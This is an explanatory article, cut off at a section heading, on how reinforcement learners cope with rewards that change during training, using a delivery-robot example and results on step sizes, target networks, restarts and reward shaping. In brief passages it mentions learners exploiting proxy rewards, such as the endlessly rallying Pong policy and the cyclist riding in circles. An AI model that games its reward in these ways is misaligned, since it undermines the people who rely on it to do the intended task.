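# Changing the reward during training: stable learning targets and changing objectives

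## What a fixed reward is and why training teams change it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the learner, by scoring what it does. A rule called the reward assigns a number to the learner's behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the learner so that behaviour with high numbers becomes more common. Engineers train robots and game-playing programs this way, and companies that build chatbots use it in the late stages of training a language model. The reward is fixed in the standard theory, but in practice the people who run the training often change it partway through, because they want something new, because the old reward measured the wrong thing, or because the learner has found a way to score well without doing the job. After each change, the learner still has predictions it formed under the old reward.

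The example used throughout is a delivery robot that carries parcels from a depot to an office block. It can cross a crowded courtyard in 15 steps or go around by a service road in 17. At first its operator rewards only speed. Later the operator decides that pedestrian safety matters more and changes the reward.

### How the learner predicts reward

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. The robot's policy settles, among other things, which way it turns at the depot gate. To compare choices the learner needs one figure for everything that follows from them, and the usual figure is the discounted return:

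G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example that fits the robot exactly. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth about 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth about 0.84. So the operator doesn't need to add a speed bonus, because discounting the one point per delivered parcel already makes the courtyard the better route.

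The robot has to learn these figures from its trips. Its prediction of the return from a given state or action is called a value estimate. It could wait until the parcel arrives and then correct every estimate along the way, but most methods update estimates after each step. The return from one state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the return from the next state, so the learner can move its estimate for the state it just left towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the state it reached. Using one estimate to correct another in this way is called bootstrapping. It saves a lot of waiting, but errors in one estimate carry over into others.

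Now suppose the operator subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each near miss with a pedestrian, and the robot has one every time it crosses the courtyard, seven steps out from the depot. The value of the courtyard route falls to 0.86 − 0.1 × 0.99⁷, or about 0.77, so the service road, still at 0.84, is now better. But at the depot gate, where the robot chooses its route, its estimate for the courtyard route is still 0.86. If it bootstraps one step at a time as it drives, the first trip corrects only the estimate for the spot where the penalty occurs, and the second trip corrects the estimate for the spot before that. The estimate at the gate doesn't change until the eighth trip.

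How much old experience the learner keeps also matters. An on-policy learner learns from what its current policy has just done. An off-policy learner can also use experience gathered by other policies, including its own earlier versions. It usually stores that experience in a replay buffer, which it samples repeatedly. Each record holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. After the operator changes the reward, the buffer still holds last month's courtyard trips, recorded with no penalty for near misses. Such outdated rewards are stale labels. Many off-policy learners also keep a target network, a delayed copy of the network that estimates value. They compute their learning targets from this copy because training a network toward its own latest output can be unstable. The targets therefore reflect older estimates until the copy is next refreshed. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues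 (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of simulated agents with a buffer of 5,000 episodes and a target network that they refreshed every 200 episodes.

Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, write that on-policy methods extend in principle to changing settings, while the more efficient methods that replay past data do not. This is right about storage, but Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that an on-policy learner still faces a moving target, even though it has no stale labels. The robot at the depot gate, for example, needs its eight trips with or without a replay buffer.

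### Rewards that come from people's judgements

The operator can count parcels. Nobody has a formula for considerate driving, or for a good answer to a question, and in such cases teams fit the reward to human judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out three steps for language models. The team trains a model that can follow users' questions; it collects people's preferences between outputs and trains a reward model on them; and it then optimises the language model, which is now the policy, against the reward model's scores. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices in this way:

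P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A one-point gap between two outputs' scores predicts that people choose the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time, and a two-point gap about 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. Two reward models can therefore make the same predictions about every comparison but give the learner quite different rewards. If a team retrains the reward model in the middle of a run, value estimates can become wrong even though people's preferences haven't changed. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, addressed this by rescaling the learned rewards to zero mean and a constant spread.

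Learning a reward from human preferences has involved a changing reward since the method's early days in deep learning. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. The policy kept training while people compared clips of its latest behaviour and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far. Because the reward kept changing, the researchers chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards behaviour that scored well. They did not test a purely value-based learner for comparison. They still had to adjust one setting, the bonus for random exploration in their robotics algorithm, which might otherwise have explored too little as the reward changed. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, also uses an on-policy algorithm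 in its version of the method, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the same approach into the fine-tuning of language models.

A rubric is an alternative to a reward model that is easier to read. Suppose a language model writes the robot's messages to customers. The rubric might give two points for a correct arrival time and one for naming the right entrance, and subtract two for a promise the robot cannot keep. A second model, the judge, checks each message against the rubric, and the total score is the reward. Lambert treats rubrics as a form of AI feedback that is specific to each prompt. Rubrics are appealing largely because they are easy to edit.

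### When a reward counts as fixed

A reward is stationary if it gives the same expected score to the same behaviour throughout training. A reward revision is any change to the reward rule after training has begun. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) describes stationarity in terms of policy performance, which is constant for any given policy when the environment is fixed. A team can therefore check for a change by freezing a copy of the robot's policy, running it on the same streets in week one and week ten, and comparing the average scores. If the streets are the same and the averages differ by more than chance, the reward has changed.

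Because the definition refers to the expected reward, individual scores can vary. A judge model that gives the same message seven points on Monday and eight on Tuesday can still provide a stationary reward, as long as the probability of each score stays the same. A fixed reward can also depend on circumstances. If the rule has always doubled the reward for deliveries in the rain, and the robot can tell when it is raining, the rule is fixed even though the reward varies. Bahrpeyma distinguishes a fixed rule with changing inputs from a rule whose parameters someone revises. By the same test, a team that keeps its rubric but replaces the judge model has probably changed the reward, because the same message may now get a different score on average.

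*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) formally states the standard theoretical assumption that neither the reward function nor the rule by which actions lead to new states changes over time. Under this assumption and some further conditions, there is a best policy that doesn't need to change, and standard algorithms can find it. Without the assumption, the paper concludes, classical algorithms "cannot help in learning optimal policies". This is too strict as a guide to practice. *Where to Intervene* (2025), which is about selecting useful actions for a learner, makes the milder assumption that the setting changes only at certain moments, so the learner can detect those moments and treat the intervals between them as stationary. This assumption suits a robot whose operator changes the reward twice a year much better than one whose operator changes it every morning.

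Even with a fixed reward, however, the learning problem is not fully stationary. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists three things that still change when the environment, including the reward, stays fixed. The learner's data change because a better policy visits new places, whereas an untrained robot mostly sees the streets near the depot. The true values change with the policy, so the courtyard entrance is worth more once the robot can find its way out the other side. The targets for bootstrapped estimates also change gradually, even while the policy stays the same.

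When the reward is a fitted model, the shift in data can make it inaccurate. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of a run. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had learned from the early clips only part of what makes for good play, and the policy then reached situations where the missing part mattered.

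### Guidance, correction and a change of goal

People revise rewards for three different purposes, and discussions often run them together.

Sometimes the team keeps the task the same and changes only the help it gives the learner. The operator might add a small bonus, called a shaping reward, for each step towards the address, and withdraw it once the robot knows the way. The robot trains on the sum of the task reward and the bonus, but the operator judges it on the task reward alone. The bonus succeeds if the best policy stays the same and the robot finds it sooner.

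In other cases the goal stays the same, but the team finds that it measured the goal badly. For example, an operator who has always wanted safe driving might use sudden braking as the sign of danger, and the robot might learn to drive past pedestrians without braking. Sudden braking was a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the operator wanted, and replacing it with the distance kept from pedestrians is a correction. Retraining a reward model on fresh comparisons usually has the same purpose. The best policy may well change under the new reward, which is not a problem. The revision succeeds if the new scores agree more closely with people's judgements, especially on behaviour that wasn't used to fit them.

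Finally, what people want may change. Keddouri and colleagues describe an operator who wants to shift a team of agents from speed to safety without restarting a run that may take days. Such a change succeeds if a different policy becomes best and the learner can reach it. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) notes that standard RLHF assumes the reward stays the same over time, so real shifts in preference look like noise in the labels. A team that pools two years of comparisons may blame the contradictions on careless raters when the raters had changed their minds.

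The same edit can serve any of these purposes. For example, the penalty of 0.1 for near misses moved the robot from the courtyard to the service road. If the operator meant it as guidance, it failed, because the courtyard route still scores higher under the task reward. If the operator's goal has changed, the new route is the intended result. If the penalty was a correction, the operator has to ask people which trips they prefer, because calculation alone can't show whether it worked. Bahrpeyma sorts methods into four classes by how the revised signal relates to the task reward. He stresses that when the task reward is known, as it is with guidance, one can sometimes prove that the best policy stays the same. A learned proxy allows at most statistical evidence that it agrees with the true objective, because that objective is never directly visible.

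### The price of revising and of holding still

Value estimates need repeated experience under one rule before they settle. If the operator changes the near-miss charge every few trips, the estimate at the depot gate will blend several rules and be correct for none of them. Even small changes to the reward can do a lot of damage. Keddouri and colleagues had a language model set the weights of a shaping reward for agents that must spread out to cover a set of landmarks. Without shaping, the agents succeeded 74.4% of the time. When the weights changed freely during training, success fell to 15.2%, although the shaping reward was only about a twentieth the size of the task reward. The same practice caused no such collapse in their two other test environments, so the result shows that a collapse is possible but is a poor guide to what usually happens.

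Keeping the reward fixed also causes problems. The robot keeps getting better at crossing the courtyard even after its operator no longer wants it to cross. If the reward is a proxy, long training gives the policy time to learn to exploit the proxy's flaws. When the reward changes, a team can avoid stale estimates by retraining from scratch, which is sensible when runs are short but means repeating a lot of training when they are long.

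A team considering a revision therefore has several decisions to make, and their order matters. It first needs to decide whether it is changing the guidance, correcting the proxy or changing the goal, because that determines what would count as success. Then it has to decide whether fixing the fault in the present reward is worth the disruption, and what form the new reward should take. Next, it decides whether to keep, relabel or discard the stored experience and value estimates from the old reward. After that, it chooses how often to revise the reward and whether to switch at once or gradually. Before the new reward takes effect, the team should agree on which test results would lead it to go ahead or go back.

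## How quickly a learner can follow a changing reward

A team that knows roughly how long a learner takes to replace its old predictions can decide whether changing the reward is worthwhile and how long to wait before judging the change. The easiest case to start with is a single estimate without bootstrapping, because it already involves much of the difficulty.

### A single estimate

Suppose the robot keeps an estimate V of the average reward for one stretch of the courtyard. After each crossing it receives a reward r and makes the update

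V ← V + α(r − V)

where the step size α is the fraction of the new error that it corrects. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 followed by a reward of 1 becomes 0.55.

The robot could let the step size shrink towards zero. If α is 1/n at the nth crossing, V is the average of all the rewards so far, and it converges to the true mean if the reward is stationary. But an average over a long history reacts slowly. If the operator changes the reward after 1,000 crossings, the old rewards still make up half of the average after 1,000 more, and their share doesn't fall to 1% until 99,000 more. With a constant step size of 0.01, their share falls to 1% after 459 crossings. However, V never settles with a constant step size, because every noisy reward moves it a little, however long the rule has stayed the same.

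To choose a constant step size, the operator has to weigh lag against noise. Suppose the mean reward rises by δ per step, and individual rewards scatter around it independently with variance σ². Let e be the error, V minus the current mean. Each update shrinks the old error to (1 − α)e and adds α times the noise, and then the mean moves away by δ:

new e = (1 − α)e + α × noise − δ

Once the process is steady, the average error is the same before and after an update, so it must equal −δ/α. In other words, the estimate lags behind the mean by δ/α. The variance v of the error must also stay the same, so v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ², which gives v = ασ²/(2 − α). The mean squared error is the square of the lag plus this variance:

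δ²/α² + ασ²/(2 − α)

With δ = 0.001 and σ = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Step size α | Squared lag | Variance from noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0000 | 0.0005 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.015 |
| 0.016 | 0.0039 | 0.0081 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0526 | 0.053 |

The best step size is near 0.016. When α is small, the best value is roughly (4δ²/σ²)^(1/3), which gives a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of about 1.1 × δ^(1/3) × σ^(2/3), or 0.11 here. Because the error scales with the cube root of the drift, the drift must be eight times slower to halve the error.

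Operators rarely know δ in advance, so they may set the step size too small or too large. In this example, a step size ten times too small multiplies the mean squared error by about 33, while one ten times too large multiplies it by about 7. If the reward is likely to keep drifting, it is therefore safer to choose a step size that is too large than one that is too small. If the reward instead jumps once and then stays put, the step size determines how fast the gap closes. The gap halves after 69 updates with α = 0.01 and after 7 with α = 0.1.

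Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) argued in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that a constant step size can be useful even when the problem doesn't change. They showed on a small test problem, and again in computer Go, that tracking the best current solution can do better than converging to a final one. This can happen when one estimate has to serve many situations. If the robot has only one figure for how busy the streets are, a figure based on the last hour is more useful than an all-time average, even if the daily pattern never changes. They also tested a method that learns the step size from experience. It had a large long-term effect on the tracking problem but only a small one on a comparable problem where the learner could converge. An adjustable step size may therefore be useful mainly for learners that have to keep tracking.

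A learner can also safely average over one kind of change. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Amiri and Magnússon, 2025) studies an environment that switches at random among a fixed set of modes, each with its own rewards and transitions. The learner can't see the current mode, and the chance of each next mode depends only on the current one. The paper proves that standard bootstrapped learning still converges for a fixed policy. Tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each state and assumes the best available choices afterwards, also converges if the learner gathers its data with a suitable fixed policy. Both converge to the values of an averaged problem, in which each mode is weighted by how often it occurs.

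This helps an operator whose reward varies with a rotating panel of raters. It doesn't help after a one-off revision, because the learner then needs values for the new rule rather than for a blend of old and new. Amiri and Magnússon also prove that, in the worst case, no method can identify the hidden mode better than guessing. But the history in their proof contains only states and actions. A learner that also sees its rewards may have much more evidence about the mode when different modes give different rewards.

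### Estimates that depend on other estimates

Bootstrapping adds a further delay, because a correction has to pass from one estimate to the next. Take a task that never ends, and suppose the operator adds 0.1 to every reward. With γ = 0.99, every true value rises by

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

A full backup recomputes every state's estimate once, exactly, from the new reward and the current estimates for the states that follow. The first full backup raises each estimate by 0.1, and the second by 0.099. Each backup removes 1% of the remaining error, so after n backups the error is 10 × 0.99ⁿ. It takes 69 backups to halve the error and 459 to cut it to 1%. With γ = 0.9, the values rise by only 1, and 44 backups cut the error to 1%. A learner with a lower γ therefore relearns faster, but it gives less weight to distant rewards that may matter.

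A learner can follow a changed reward more easily in tasks with a definite end. If every delivery takes at most 25 steps, the first exact backup makes the estimates for the last step exact, the second does the same for the step before it, and so on. At most 25 exact backups correct all the estimates, even with γ = 1.

These counts are a best case. A real learner visits one place at a time and receives noisy rewards, so it may need many trips to approximate a single full backup. The count of eight trips for the robot at the depot gate, for example, assumes no noise and updates that fully correct its estimate. Long training can also leave a neural network less able to learn, which these calculations don't include.

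Updating some value estimates faster than others can do more harm than updating them all slowly. In the endless task, adding 0.1 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because all values rise by the same amount. But the estimates for actions the robot takes often will rise first, so for a while those actions look better than the ones it seldom takes, even if one of the seldom-taken actions is best.

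### How often to refresh the learner's own targets

A learner with a target network faces a similar choice between stability and speed even if nobody changes the reward. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two usual ways to refresh the delayed copy. A hard update overwrites it with the current network every K steps. A soft update moves it slightly at every step:

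target ← τ × current + (1 − τ) × target

This is the same update as for a single estimate, with τ as the step size. A smaller τ or a longer interval K makes the targets steadier but less up to date.

Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, asked how long the interval K should be. (They call K a frequency, but a larger K means fewer refreshes.) They analyse a tabular learner and treat everything between two refreshes as one approximate full backup. The frozen copy supplies the targets, K updates average out some of the noise, and the refresh starts the next backup. If E is the largest error in any estimate, one round leaves an average error of at most

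γE + (aE + b)/√K

where a and b are constants that depend on the problem. While E is large, most of the progress comes from the factor γ, so the learner does best with many rough backups. As E gets small, the term b/√K sets a floor, and only a longer interval can lower it. They conclude that K should grow by a factor of γ^(−2/3) at each refresh. For γ = 0.99 this is about 0.7% each time, so the interval doubles after roughly 100 refreshes.

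In theory, a growing interval is only slightly better than the best constant one, removing a logarithmic factor from the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. The difference was clearer in experiments. Weissmann and colleagues used a 4 × 4 grid in which some squares give a random reward of either −2.1 or 2.0. These squares are slightly worse than ordinary ones on average, but a learner can easily overrate them after a few high rewards. At γ = 0.9, constant intervals of 1,000 and 10,000 updates made early progress and then got stuck with large errors, and only an interval of 100,000 brought the error down to about 0.1. Growing intervals reached the lowest final errors. At γ = 0.95, though, a schedule that began at 1,000 could still leave a substantial error, so growing the interval doesn't correct every poor starting value. Growing intervals also made training more stable for a neural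 network learning to land a simulated spacecraft, although the researchers replaced the usual optimiser with a simpler one to stay close to their theory.

The reward stayed fixed in all of this work, but the argument depends on how far the estimates are from the true values, and revising the reward can suddenly increase that distance. This suggests shortening the interval between target network updates after a revision, then letting it grow again. Otherwise the target network would be updated least often when the learner has the most to relearn. Weissmann and colleagues did not test this, but they outline a rule that updates the target network once the current round reaches a chosen accuracy. A team could loosen that accuracy after a revision.

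Pleiss and colleagues choose which experiences to learn from instead of changing the interval. Suppose the robot's estimate for some spot is 0.80. The delayed copy gives a target of 0.84, but the current network gives 0.77. The learner would probably have to undo an update towards 0.84 after the next refresh. They score the agreement between the targets by dividing the current network's error by the sum of that error and the gap between the two targets, which here gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.07) = 0.3. The score is 1 if both targets lie in the same direction from the estimate and the current network's is at least as far away. The learner draws twice as many stored experiences as it needs and trains on the half with the higher scores.

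On ten Atari games, the new method raised the median peak score by 38%, with a 95% confidence interval across games from about 4% to 99%. Training took 3.3% longer. The extra data alone did not explain the gain, because a standard learner performed much the same when its batch was doubled. In six simulated control tasks, a normalised measure of performance throughout training rose from 0.640 to 0.705 on average. The test most relevant to following a changing reward used four small games and made the refresh interval ten times longer. With the longer interval, a similar measure fell from 0.292 to 0.226 for the standard learner but only from 0.420 to 0.411 for the new method.

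This is fairly good evidence that the method protects a learner from old value estimates, but it wouldn't protect one from old rewards. Both targets contain the same stored reward, so an outdated reward shifts them equally and comparing them can't reveal it. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks could be wrong in the same direction, and that they have no general guarantee for this way of selecting data.

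### The loss that no learner can avoid

A better algorithm can reduce the delay, but there is a limit to how much. To state the limit, researchers use two quantities, which Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) define in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Dynamic regret is the reward the learner loses relative to a policy that is always the best one for the reward in force:

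dynamic regret = sum over episodes of (best expected return − expected return of the learner's policy)

The variation budget is the total amount by which the problem changes over the run. The reward part adds up the largest change in reward at any state and action, for each step of the episode and each pair of successive episodes. The transition part is a similar sum. If a delivery lasts 25 steps and the operator changes the reward by up to 0.1 at every step, that revision uses 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 of the budget. Reversing it later uses another 2.5. Because only the largest change at each step counts, a revision that affects one street corner can use as much of the budget as one that affects the whole city.

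When the reward and transitions are fixed, the best algorithms have regret that grows roughly with √T, where T is the number of steps. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that with a variation budget B, every algorithm must in the worst case lose at least an amount of order B^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Their proof divides the run into stretches of N steps and gives the learner a new problem in each. Leaving out constants and the size of the problem, the argument goes as follows:

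- If the new problem differs from the old one by about 1/√N, the learner needs most of the stretch to tell them apart, and it loses about √N in the process.
- There are T/N stretches, so the total loss is about T/√N.
- Each change uses 1/√N of the budget, so B is about T/N^(3/2), and N is therefore about (T/B)^(2/3).
- Substituting this value of N gives a loss of T × (B/T)^(1/3), which equals B^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

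Over a million steps, a learner on a fixed problem loses about √T = 1,000 in total, or 0.001 per step. With a budget of 1, it loses about 10,000, or 0.01 per step. With a budget of 1,000, which corresponds to a drift of 0.001 per step, it loses about 100,000, or 0.1 per step. These figures leave out constants, so they are useful for comparison but not as forecasts. Still, the last one is close to the typical error of 0.11 for the single estimate, and both depend on the cube root of the drift.

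When the reward is fixed, the loss per step falls as 1/√T over a run of T steps, so a longer run helps. If the reward keeps drifting at the same rate, a longer run doesn't reduce the loss per step.

The usual way to approach this limit is to restart periodically. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) introduces RestartQ-UCB, an algorithm that starts every estimate at the highest possible return and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Untried actions therefore keep high estimates until the algorithm tries them and experience lowers those estimates. After a set period, it erases everything and starts again. Its regret has the same order in B and T as the lower bound, and the remaining gap is a factor of the cube root of the episode length, about 2.9 for a 25-step delivery. The formula for N above gives the best time between restarts, which over a million steps is roughly 10,000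 steps for a budget of 1 and 100 steps for a budget of 1,000.

Setting this schedule requires knowing the budget in advance. An adaptive algorithm by Zhou and colleagues doesn't require this but has a weaker guarantee, with regret of order T^(3/4). For a budget of 1 over a million steps, this comes to nearly 0.04 per step instead of 0.01. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) removes most of that extra regret with a method called MASTER, which runs an existing algorithm, tests for signs of change and restarts when it finds them. In linear bandits, which are problems with a single decision at a time, its regret is of the order of the smaller of √(LT) and B^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √T, where L is roughly the number of changes. With two changes in a million steps, √(LT) is about 1,400, or 0.0014 per step. So a few abrupt revisions to the reward can cause far less regret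 than the bound for continuous drift suggests.

It is less clear how useful these guarantees are for runs of realistic length. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) works out the tightest form that MASTER's bound can take, which matters because formulas such as T^(2/3) omit constants. For example, if the constant were 100 and rewards lay between 0 and 1, the bound would guarantee nothing in runs shorter than a million steps, because it would exceed the largest possible loss.

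Nonaka and colleagues argue that RestartQ-UCB is also wasteful in practice, because it discards everything it has learned on a fixed schedule, even when its policy is still good. One of their three proposed changes is a partial restart, which raises each old estimate only as far as the variation budget requires. In the delivery example, with rewards between 0 and 1, a full restart sets the estimates for the first step back to 25. But if no reward has changed by more than 0.1, no true value has moved by more than 2.5, so adding 2.5 to the old estimate is enough. They consider knowing the budget a strong assumption, but a team that revises its own reward knows how large the revision is. If the revision only lowers rewards, estimates that were high enough before don't need raising.

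In an adaptive restart, the learner restarts only when doing so seems likely to increase its total reward. It divides the rest of the run into windows of the same length as its original learning period. Suppose it earned a reward of 40 while learning, 100 in its best window and 90 in the latest one. With ten windows left, continuing would bring 900 and restarting would bring 40 + 9 × 100 = 940, so it restarts. With three windows left, continuing would bring 270 and restarting 240, so it continues. In a selective restart, the learner also decides when to restart, but it adjusts only the estimates along the path that led to a surprising result.

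Nonaka and colleagues tested these methods in randomly generated problems with five states and five actions, and in a "combination lock" in which rewards are hard to find. Adaptive and partial restarts together cut dynamic regret by 74% in the random problems and by 45% in the lock when changes were abrupt. Selective restarts, which they combined with a different base algorithm, cut it by 91% in the lock. They ran each trial only five times, and the problems are tiny. The selective method also began to drift from the best policy after several thousand episodes. The results show that fixed schedules can be wasteful, but not how much these methods would help a neural network.

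### The cost of recomputing values

Following a changing reward takes computing time, in addition to any reward lost along the way. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) study how much computation it takes to keep an accurate estimate of the best achievable return after a small change to a decision problem that has already been solved. The change affects only one action in one state, and either alters the reward or moves some probability from one next state to another. In the worst case, the average time per change is almost proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps in an episode. This is roughly the size of the whole problem, so updating the solution can take nearly as long as starting again.

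The result depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted but unproven conjecture. Roughly, it holds that for certain logic puzzles no general method is much faster than trying every combination. If the conjecture is true, it is also hard to find out whether any set in one large collection lies entirely inside a set in another. Papadimitriou and Peng build one collection into the decision problem and introduce the other through a long series of small changes. The best achievable return reaches at least a quarter of the episode length at some point if there is a match, and never exceeds a hundredth of the episode length if there is none. A fast way to update the value would therefore reveal whether there is a match faster than the conjecture allows.

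They also show that a learner can adapt to a new action much more easily than to a change in an existing one. A new action can only raise the best achievable return, which can rise noticeably only a limited number of times before it reaches its maximum. Changes to existing actions can raise and lower that return indefinitely.

Papadimitriou and Peng acknowledge that a worst-case result is never conclusive in deep learning, and there are good reasons to expect ordinary revisions to be easier. In their construction, an adversary chooses every change, and a single change can alter the value of the whole problem. A near-miss penalty in the courtyard affects best values only where the best route goes through the courtyard. The theorem also requires an accurate value after each change, but the robot only has to rank two routes. Once its estimate for the courtyard falls below 0.84, it will take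 the service road, even if the estimate has not reached 0.77. Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that restarting may be better than updating, which seems right if a revision affects most of the task. For a local revision, it makes sense to try updating first.

### Detecting a change that nobody announced

An operator who revises the reward can tell the learner when it changes. When nobody does, for example because a supplier has updated the judge model or a sensor has started to fail, the learner has to infer the change from its own results. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) combines several established techniques for doing this in an algorithm called MORPHIN.

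MORPHIN is a form of tabular Q-learning. At the end of each episode, it checks for a change using the Page–Hinkley test, which compares the episode's total reward with the running average and adds up the deviations beyond a small tolerance. If the sum passes a threshold, MORPHIN returns to fully random exploration and gradually reduces it again, but keeps all its value estimates as a starting point.

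It also varies the step size according to the size of the latest error:

α* = α + (α_max − α) / (1 + e^−(|error| − k))

The researchers report choosing k = 5 and other settings by trial. With k = 5, an error of 5 puts the step size halfway between its minimum and maximum, and an error of 10 puts it more than 99% of the way up. These settings depend on the scale of the reward. The delivery robot's values are all below 1, so with k = 5 its step size would almost always stay at its minimum.

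The threshold involves a similar compromise, because a lower one would catch small changes sooner but cause more false alarms, each of which sends the learner back to random exploration. De la Rosa and colleagues give a tolerance of 0.5 and a threshold of 300. If the reward per episode suddenly fell by 100, the sum would pass the threshold in about four episodes. If it fell by 2, this would take at least 200 episodes, and probably longer because the running average would also fall.

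In the main test, an agent on a 9 × 9 grid had to reach a corner worth 100 points, and the reward moved to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. The test had 1,000 trials of 1,500 episodes each. After the first three changes, MORPHIN needed on average 136, 175 and 168 episodes to converge again. Ordinary Q-learning needed 256 after the first change and did not converge within 300 episodes after either of the next two. Over the whole run, MORPHIN took about 23,300 steps and ordinary Q-learning took about 40,700, or 1.7 times as many.

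The comparison somewhat favors MORPHIN. The ordinary learner reduced its exploration once and never increased it again, so it had little chance of finding a prize that had moved. A learner that kept exploring at a constant rate would have been a harder test. So would one that resumed exploring when the operator signaled a change, which would also show how much time it takes to detect the change.

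In the other main test, the agent controlled the lights at a simulated road junction while de la Rosa and colleagues changed the amount of traffic. When traffic grew heavier at episode 3,000, MORPHIN detected the change and recovered quickly, while the ordinary learner's performance suffered for much longer. When traffic became lighter at episode 8,000, MORPHIN did not detect the change, because the new rewards lay within the range it had already encountered. This did little harm, since both agents' results improved anyway.

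The same blind spot could matter more after a change of reward. Suppose the robot always takes the courtyard and the operator, without telling it, adds a large bonus for the service road. The robot's scores don't change, so neither the Page–Hinkley test nor the adaptive restart rule of Nonaka and colleagues would trigger. The robot will find the bonus only if it sometimes tries the service road.

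## Changing extra guidance without changing the task

Guidance is the safest part of a reward to change, because the task reward stays in place and a team can sometimes prove that the best policy is still the same. A careless bonus, however, can make a different policy best. Suppose the operator gives the robot a bonus of 0.05 for every step nearer to the address and no penalty for steps away. Direct delivery is worth 0.86 for the parcel plus about 0.70 in bonuses, or about 1.56. Stepping forwards and backwards forever without delivering the parcel is worth more, at 0.05 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 2.5. Bahrpeyma recounts a well-known case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal and it learned to ride in circles.

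### A bonus that cancels out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

It gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Along a path from s₀ to s_T, the discounted bonuses add up as follows:

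[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each state in between appears twice, and its two terms cancel, so the sum is said to telescope. For example, s₁ contributes +γΦ(s₁) on arrival and −γΦ(s₁) on departure. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) uses this result to show that returns with and without the bonus differ only by the two end terms. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, the other term goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Single steps around a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but the robot can't raise its total bonus by looping.

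The same reasoning applies from any state onwards. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) states that shaping lowers the best achievable value of every action in state s by Φ(s). If the depot gate has a potential of 0.5, the value of the courtyard route falls from 0.86 to 0.36 and that of the service road from 0.84 to 0.34, so the courtyard route is still ahead by 0.02.

Tasks that end need one more condition, because γ^T Φ(s_T) no longer vanishes. Suppose the robot can also end its trip by tipping over, and the operator has given the doorstep a potential of 2 whether or not the robot is upright. Tipping over there after 14 steps leaves a bonus of 2 × 0.99¹⁴, or about 1.74, which is twice the value of a delivery. The usual condition is that every terminal state has a potential of zero. Bahrpeyma warns that a learned potential won't meet this condition by itself, so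 the programmer has to impose it.

Sometimes the designer wants to recommend an action rather than a state. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) lists a version of shaping for this, whose potential depends on both the state and the action: F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). This shaping lowers each action's value by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. If the operator gives the courtyard turn a potential of 0.1 and the service road none, their values become 0.76 and 0.84, so the recommended route has the lower value. The learner has to add Φ(s, a) back to each value before it chooses an action.

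Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: without assumptions about the task, no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy under every possible rule for how actions lead to new states. People sometimes overstate this result, but another bonus may still be harmless in a particular task.

### The link with initial values

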